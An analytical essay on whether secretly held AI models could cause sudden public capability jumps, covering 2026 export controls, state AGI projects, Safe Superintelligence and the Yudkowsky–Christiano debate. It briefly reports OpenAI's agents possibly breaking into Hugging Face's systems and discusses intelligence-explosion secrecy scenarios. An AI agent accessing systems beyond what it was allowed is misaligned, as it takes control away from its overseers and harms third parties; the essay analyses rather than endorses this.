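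The two sides disagree about why this was necessary. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's view that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to use Fable 5 to unlock the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique only led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. It adds that every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5. Both sides have an interest in their own version. Anthropic named the models it tested, but the government's original letter gave no specific details of its concern.

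On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it disappeared. The order probably moved the public frontier backwards, since customers had to return to older models while Anthropic kept the new one. This private slack came from a government decision, not secret research. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the American use of export controls on AI.

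The government gained earlier access to future models. Anthropic promised to let designated agencies test any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, before release. It also promised a significant amount of computing power and staff to work with the government's testers. The German broadcaster DW reported that such commitments were a condition for lifting the controls, and that the administration had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

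The restrictions also affected allied countries. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 model releases from June 2018 to May 2026. Companies had delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU and 7 percent in Britain, usually because of regulation there. In the first five months of 2026 they delayed no public releases in either place, but they gave several models only to selected organisations. The study concludes that American security concerns may now limit European access more than European rules do.

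In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the leaders of the largest American AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its heads include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The force will coordinate the work of federal agencies, but Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). It will also consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Nothing in the announcement suggests that the force will build AI, despite its name.

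### Could a government have a better model than the companies?

There is no public evidence that any government has a secret frontier model of its own. This doesn't prove that none exists, since outsiders also had no evidence about differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, for at least 16 years. But a frontier model is probably harder to hide than a method that fits in a few pages, because it needs a huge number of chips from a handful of suppliers, a large power supply and researchers whose disappearance from the leading companies would be noticeable.

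Governments also buy AI models from private companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced special Claude models for American security agencies, which it said refused fewer requests involving classified material. An agency with much better models of its own would have less need to buy commercial ones, though it might buy them for other departments or to hide what it had.

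The best objection to the idea that states break the efficient-market argument is that they may depend on private companies for models, chips and staff. If they do, they get their AI from people who want to sell it, and the usual market pressures apply to those suppliers. In the 1940s the American government could outspend any company. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Anthropic alone has committed more than 20 times as much to computing power.

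Early access to a model gives a government only part of the company's lead. If government testers receive the model halfway through a release lag of three and a half months, they are about seven weeks ahead of the public.

A state could extend its lead by blocking releases, as the June order showed. But developers in other countries would keep releasing models, and open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. Blocking releases in one country would therefore give it a lead of months over foreign developers. The gap might grow if those developers had been relying on distillation from the blocked models.

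The objection is strong against the claim that a government is secretly years ahead, but weaker against the claim that one is using AI in secret. An agency can apply an ordinary commercial model, with fewer restrictions, to intercepted messages or other data that no company has. Outsiders would know roughly how good the model was but not what the agency could do with it. A lead of a few months may also matter much more in hacking than in commerce, because an intruder who gets into a network can stay there after the defenders have caught up.

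### Proposals for a state-run project

Some people want governments to stop relying on companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would start a project by 2027 or 2028 to build superintelligence, because companies could not protect it from foreign spies. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI with human-level general abilities.

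The U.S. government has not adopted this plan. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which he compared in the order to the Manhattan Project. It is meant to use AI for scientific research, with government supercomputers and data but also with help from private companies, including the leading AI developers.

A state-run project could build up more private slack than any company. It might keep its secrets for longer, which would give it a much larger edge. It could also combine methods that companies now hide from one another, although the gain would depend on how much those methods overlap.

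Critics object that rivals would respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that China would not wait for the United States to gain a permanent advantage, and would probably sabotage the project if it could. A facility large enough to train the models would be easy to find. The history of the Manhattan Project supports only part of this argument, because the Soviet Union had spies inside the project but did not stop or delay the American bomb.

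The research group Forethought raised another objection in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024). Merging the leading efforts would remove the competition that now limits any one group's power, and a small number of officials might gain control of a technology no one else had. Forethought was less certain how a merger would affect security. A single project would have fewer places to protect, but it would be a more attractive target, and a foreign government that broke in would get everything at once.

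The pace of visible progress would depend heavily on whether companies could keep selling models alongside the project. If they could, customers would still see the technology improve. But a government that wanted the best researchers and most of the chips might not let them.

### Safe Superintelligence

A private holder of such a capability may also not want to sell it. A trading firm seeks profit, but an AI that predicts prices makes money only while other traders lack it. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. SSI planned to earn nothing until it succeeded. 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) reports that the company published no research in its first two years, and quotes its phrase for this approach, "scale in peace".

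If SSI made steady progress in private and released nothing until the end, it would be a nearly pure example of unused capability accumulating, though its small size limited how much could accumulate. Its LinkedIn page listed 33 people in July 2026, when it still had no revenue and no plan to sell AI products in the near future, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026).

SSI has needed outside money and chips. It had raised $7 billion when the chipmaker Nvidia bought a substantial stake in July 2026. SSI said the deal would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Press reports put the investment at $5 billion, and Nvidia said it had first closely examined SSI's secret research. Showing the research to an investor is a way around Arrow's problem of selling information, but here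 it worked only for Nvidia, which could see the work because it had something SSI wanted.

Sutskever had already become less firm about waiting. In a November 2025 interview, he said the company might release something sooner if superintelligence took a long time to build, and that it was valuable for people to see powerful AI at work. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said SSI planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at one of SSI's backers, then wrote that he had received access to what would be the year's most important model release, but he did not name its developer. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported at the end of August that a first product could be near, but SSI had announced nothing. If these reports were right, investors were trying the model before the public knew its name, and SSI was preparing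 to release it after little more than two years, despite having promised to sell nothing before reaching its goal.

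## When would hidden progress cause a sudden jump, and for whom?

Whenever Safe Superintelligence releases its first model, the public will get all of the company's progress since 2024 at once. Customers will see a jump only if the model is better than what other companies already sell. Most developers release models every few months, some time after their staff begin using them, and this kind of delay doesn't cause a jump.

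### Why a steady lag causes no jump

If a developer improves its internal model a little every month and releases each version exactly four months later, the graph of public capability is the graph of internal capability shifted by four months. The delay can't add a sudden jump that the internal graph lacks.

This remains true if progress inside the company speeds up. Suppose staff see monthly gains of 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3 units, where one unit is the progress the company used to make in a month. Customers see the same gains four months later. They notice the pace triple, as the staff did, but no release brings more than 3 units.

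If progress speeds up from 1 unit a month to 3 while public releases stay four months behind internal models, the gap between what staff and customers can use grows from 4 units to 12. Even a very large gap causes a jump only when it closes all at once.

Hidden progress can cause a sudden jump if a company holds its models back for longer than usual and then releases the newest one. It can also do so if progress speeds up between two releases, so that the second is a much bigger improvement than customers expect, or if secrecy ends suddenly. Suppose the leader's secret methods triple its effective compute, which is about a year's worth of improvement in methods, and a former employee publishes them all. Every rival can then gain that year of progress in the few months it takes to train new models.

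### How large a jump would be

At the old rate, a company makes one month of progress per month. If it works at three times that rate, it makes three. So:

jump, in months of past progress = months held × internal speed

"Months held" is the time inside the company between the last model it released and the next one. "Internal speed" is the company's rate of progress during that time, divided by the earlier rate. If the speed changes during that time, each month's progress has to be calculated separately and then added up.

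| Months held | Internal speed | Jump | Jump minus the time that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 times | 6 months | 0 |
| 6 | 3 times | 18 months | 12 months |
| 12 | 10 times | 120 months | 108 months |

The last column matters because customers who get nothing for six months and then six months' worth of progress are back on the old trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, corrects for such delays in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been improving by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. It has made 100 years of progress in 5 years, which the group counts as a discontinuity of 95 years. If nothing improves for a century and then the whole century's expected progress arrives at once, the group counts no discontinuity.

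The group sets its threshold at ten years of extra progress. Extra progress is the time a company holds its models back, multiplied by one less than its internal speed as a multiple of the old speed. Twelve months at ten times the old speed therefore gives nine years of extra progress, just short of the threshold. To reach it, a company would have to hold its models back for ten years at twice the old speed, five years at three times, a little over 13 months at ten times, or six months at 21 times.

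The last column assumes that customers wait as long as the company holds progress back. They wait less if the company also eliminates its usual release lag. For example, a developer that normally releases models six months late, stops releasing them for a year and then ships its newest model delivers 18 months of progress after a 12-month wait. Its customers end up six months ahead of the old trend even though its development didn't speed up.

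Rivals' releases make the jump smaller, because customers can buy the second-best model in the meantime. Suppose the leader stops releasing models, and its closest rival is two months behind, moves at the same speed and releases each model three and a half months after finishing it. Customers are never more than five and a half months behind the leader, however long the leader waits. If both companies work at three times the past pace, those five and a half months equal 16.5 months of progress at the past pace.

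This protection weakens if only the leader speeds up. If a rival starts two months behind and keeps the old pace while the leader moves at triple speed for six months, the gap grows to 14 months of progress at the old pace.

### How often technology has jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as the size of ships and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The group collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly, then looked for those with good enough data. For each new record in a trend, researchers extrapolated from the earlier records, usually along a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated how many years early the new one had come. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to call the departure "robust".

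They found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, which came from 63 events and appeared in 20 of the 38 trends. Only ten events produced a robust discontinuity of more than a century, and about 1.4 percent of new records were jumps of this kind. The two AI trends, the strength of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in image recognition, had no jump of even ten years. The image recognition trend included the 2012 results of AlexNet, the program that made neural networks popular.

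These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the group looked for cases where people already suspected a jump. Twelve of its 38 trends had a robust jump of over a century's worth of progress. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a much lower estimate. Of 50 technologies, 12 seemed to have had a big jump, and the author guessed that about a third of those, or 4 of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' tests.

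The atomic bomb is the best-known example of a sudden jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend. But the group found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. Early bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT cost about $10,000 a ton. The cost data are weak, but they show that the size of a jump depends on the measure. An unreleased AI model could likewise far exceed its predecessors on a test but offer customers little more for their money.

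Secrecy doesn't explain most of the ten largest jumps. Governments developed three of them in secret: the atomic bomb, the first intercontinental missile and the Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away in 1918. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) suggests causes for all three that don't depend on secrecy. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it was bound to be much faster than the fastest plane. The Paris Gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

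The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is a better analogy for hidden progress. Planes had been getting faster for 16 years, but they did not affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles. That plane travelled about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Delaying a release can have the same effect as the range limit, because steady improvement does not appear in the public record until the release, when it appears all at once.

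The size of a jump also depends on which trend you extend. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship that weighed about five times as much as any before it, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that fit the accelerating growth of warships. If AI progress is already accelerating when a company releases a hidden model, the recent rate is a fairer baseline than the average of the past decade, and the model is a smaller jump relative to it.

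### Who would experience the jump

The same release can be a large jump for one group and no jump for another. Suppose that, measured in months of past progress, a leading developer's best internal model is 18 months ahead of anything on sale, and its closest rival's hidden model is 14 months ahead. Government testers have tried an early version of the leader's model that was 10 months ahead. Then the leader releases its best model.

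| Observer | Best model the observer had used | Jump on release day |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's staff | 18 months ahead | 0 |
| Rival's staff | 14 months ahead | 4 months |
| Government testers | 10 months ahead | 8 months |
| Customers | On sale already | 18 months |

**The developer's staff** use each version as it arrives, so even very fast progress looks continuous to them. But if managers let only one team use the best model, most employees will learn about it roughly when customers do.

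**Rivals** compare the new model with their own hidden work, not with the public frontier. A rival whose internal model was 20 months ahead would not be surprised and could respond by releasing it. OpenAI and Anthropic were probably both in this position in November 2026, when each published results from unreleased models. A developer that releases everything it builds, as some makers of open models nearly do, is in much the same position as customers.

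A rival can also be surprised by the leader's method even when the score is unremarkable. If the leader reached 18 months with a tenth of the usual computing power, the rival can infer little about what comes next from its own 14-month model.

**Customers** see the largest jump in the best model available to them, but they don't make full use of it right away, as their low spending on Fable 5 showed. The economic effects therefore arrive more gradually than the jump itself.

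**Governments** differ in how early they learn about new models. American agencies can now test some models before release, while most other governments learn about them when the public does. If a foreign agency never releases a model but uses it to break into another government's networks, that government has no release date to prepare for, and the damage may be the first sign.

### Yudkowsky's case for jumps

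Christiano expects competitors to build and sell a slightly weaker version of any important AI first. Yudkowsky's main reply, in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is that many companies can invest in a field while few work on the approach that turns out to matter. Many companies were investing in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team with about 15 people and comparable computing power was trying to build a similar system. The Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with what the world spent on travel. Similarly, companies could spend a trillion dollars on AI, and the decisive system could still be "a weird prototype off to one side".

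Yudkowsky also argues that people often miss available opportunities. The investor Peter Thiel uses "secrets" to mean important truths that are knowable but that few people know. Yudkowsky reads Christiano's thesis as requiring that there be no such secrets in AI, so that nobody could spend $1 billion on the right approach before others had spent $100 million on it.

He thinks the real world is rarely so efficient. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he points out that financial markets reacted late to Covid-19 and to trouble in American mortgages, even though anyone could have profited by acting earlier. Far fewer people can build a frontier model than can buy or sell a share. If traders miss such opportunities, AI companies probably do too.

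Christiano accepted that big jumps happen in neglected areas, and he estimated the size of AlphaZero's jump in Go. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo rating scale. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaZero was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five years, or 11 years ahead of schedule. Christiano took off a few years for better hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play, then raised the figure again and settled on about ten years. By that estimate, AlphaZero just about meets AI Impacts' threshold.

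Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the same disagreement two months later. A new program, EfficientZero, had learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames. By one outside estimate, its predecessor would have needed about four times as many. Yudkowsky thought that a neglected line of research could leap ahead in the same way just before AI became dangerous. Christiano wasn't much surprised, since he guessed that the two previous years had brought fourfold and twofold gains, and few people were working on the problem.

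But he agreed that his view depends on transformative AI coming from mainstream research, with more people working on it than worked on language models in 2021. He said it would seriously challenge his view if clever ideas in uncrowded areas led to big commercial uses of AI.

Since then, events have mostly favoured Christiano on this point. The strongest systems of 2026 are language models, which had attracted enormous investment by then. But secrecy can still limit investment in a particular method, because if only one company knows about it, only that company is investing in it, however much the others spend on AI. OpenAI may have been in this position with reasoning models before it released o1, though DeepSeek and others caught up within months.

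Yudkowsky also expected a wide gap between what a laboratory can build and what a company can sell. Developers might have reason to hide an intermediate version. In one of his examples, an AI can design advanced nanotechnology, but not well enough to give its owners a decisive advantage. They wait to reveal it because showing it would attract unwelcome attention. Christiano's argument depends on somebody selling the weaker version, which doesn't happen in this case.

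### Smooth inside, sudden outside

A newer argument for jumps relies on an intelligence explosion rather than a neglected idea. In an intelligence explosion, AI does most AI research and improves itself faster and faster until it far surpasses people. Staff who worked with each new version would see rapid but fairly continuous progress. Customers might still see large steps, because each release would contain more progress than the last. With a release every four months, each one would bring 12 months of progress at the old pace if progress were three times as fast, and 40 months if it were ten times as fast.

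A company whose AI was speeding up its own research would also have reasons to delay releasing its best model for longer. The model would be worth more as a researcher than as a product. Announcing the speedup might lead rivals to race harder, and might lead the government to slow the company down or take it over. If the government wanted the technology for national security, it might insist on secrecy.

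One objection is that customers could adapt even to large steps if the acceleration were gradual and predictable. Another is that a cheap model is good enough for many tasks, and a model with 40 more months of progress will do them no better. These are good reasons to expect less disruption in ordinary business, but they apply much less to hacking and AI research, where a lead of a few months can be decisive.

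*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes such a case. In early 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, decides not to release its model Agent-2. The company gives safety as the reason, but mainly wants the model for its own research. Only a small group of staff, some American officials and Chinese spies know how good the model is.

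Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress (improvement in its methods), and Agent-3 raises it to four times the original pace. In July OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of Agent-3, when its American rivals are only approaching what OpenBrain had in January. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week and is available only inside the company.

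Agent-4's 50-fold speed-up applies only to methods. If methods supply half of AI progress and growth in computing power supplies the other half, progress as a whole would be about 25 times as fast. A hold would then have to last nearly five months to pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, compared with the two and a half months the formula gives if all progress speeds up 50-fold. *AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story, so it is not evidence that such speeds are possible, but it does show how an ordinary delay could cause a jump.

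### Reasons to expect smaller jumps

A company that hides a model still uses it, and some of the benefit reaches customers early, for example through cheaper models trained on its answers. The final jump would then be smaller than the formula predicts.

Christiano makes a similar point about the developer itself. If a system can improve itself beyond control in a day, he says, a system years earlier could have done so in a month, and that one would have gone first. Yudkowsky answers that a tiny change in design can make an enormous difference to the result, as in a nuclear reactor, where each neutron causes the release of more neutrons. If each one produces 0.999 new ones on average, a single neutron leads to about 1,000 in total and the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 the number keeps growing.

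The analogy leaves out how long each round takes. At 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles after about 700 rounds, which is quick in a reactor because a round can take a fraction of a second. If a round of AI improvement took a week, 700 rounds would take 13 years, though AI might gain far more than 0.1 percent per round. Crossing such a threshold changes the direction of the process at once, but its speed depends on the size of the gain and the length of the round.

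Rivals also limit a hidden lead, since they have usually caught up with published results within months, either by learning the method or by finding their own. This limit is weaker during an intelligence explosion, because the leader can advance much further than usual in those months.

A company with a large lead is less constrained by the need for revenue, and Anthropic has enough cash to pay for a $100 billion secret project. A company could also earn money from a hidden model, for example by using it to trade shares. But developers learn from watching customers use their models, and a company that stopped releasing models would lose that information.

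The project's size also makes secrecy difficult, because hundreds of employees would know that something unusual was happening. The data centres would be weaker evidence of the project, since the company could have built them years earlier for ordinary reasons.

Leaks by employees might become less of a risk as AI takes over the work. An AI worker can't talk to a journalist or take a job with a rival. The company can read everything it writes, question it at any time and erase its memory after each task. A small team might direct thousands of such workers, while other AI systems monitored the staff's computers for signs of a leak. Managers could move everyone else to unrelated projects, since a wave of departures might reveal the change.

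Even if an employee warned the public that a model had begun to improve itself, people might dismiss the warning because they have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. The employee would probably need proof, such as records of the model's work or a large set of internal documents.

The events of 2026 suggest that companies are still a long way from this kind of secrecy. News of Mythos Preview leaked about a month after Anthropic's staff received the model, and people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic described them to a reporter. AI workers can also expose a project by accident, as OpenAI's agents could have done by breaking into Hugging Face's systems. For now, if a company held back a model for a long time, customers would probably still learn that it existed.

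### What the 2026 figures imply

The best-documented recent release lag, from Mythos Preview to Fable 5, was about three and a half months. Anthropic had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress by September, so the internal speed was probably between 1 and 2. The table shows what customers would get if a company released its newest model without warning.

| Hold | At the old speed | At twice the old speed |
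|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months (Mythos Preview to Fable 5) | 3.5 months | 7 months |
| 7 months (GPT-4, from the end of training) | 7 months | 14 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |

All of these are far below ten years, even before subtracting the time customers waited. The jump to Mythos Preview fits this range. It was worth about six months of progress, and customers waited four months for a comparable model, so they ended up about two months ahead of the old trend, which is one sixtieth of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

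Companies may withhold some abilities for longer than they delay releasing a model. By early December, Anthropic's staff had been able to use Mythos Preview's hacking skills for more than nine months, and the company still blocked most hacking tasks for ordinary users. If it removed those blocks overnight, customers could gain about nine months of hacking progress at once, minus whatever they could already get from other models. The same applies to help with building frontier AI, which Anthropic also restricts.

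A developer may be further ahead than published figures show. But even a company that had secretly worked at twice the old speed for two years would deliver four years of progress, only two more than customers expected. A ten-year jump within the next year or two would require faster progress than any developer has reported.

However, progress could speed up quickly, and the evidence would arrive late. A developer's risk report can be a month out of date when it appears, and at ten times the old speed, that month would contain as much progress as ten months did before.
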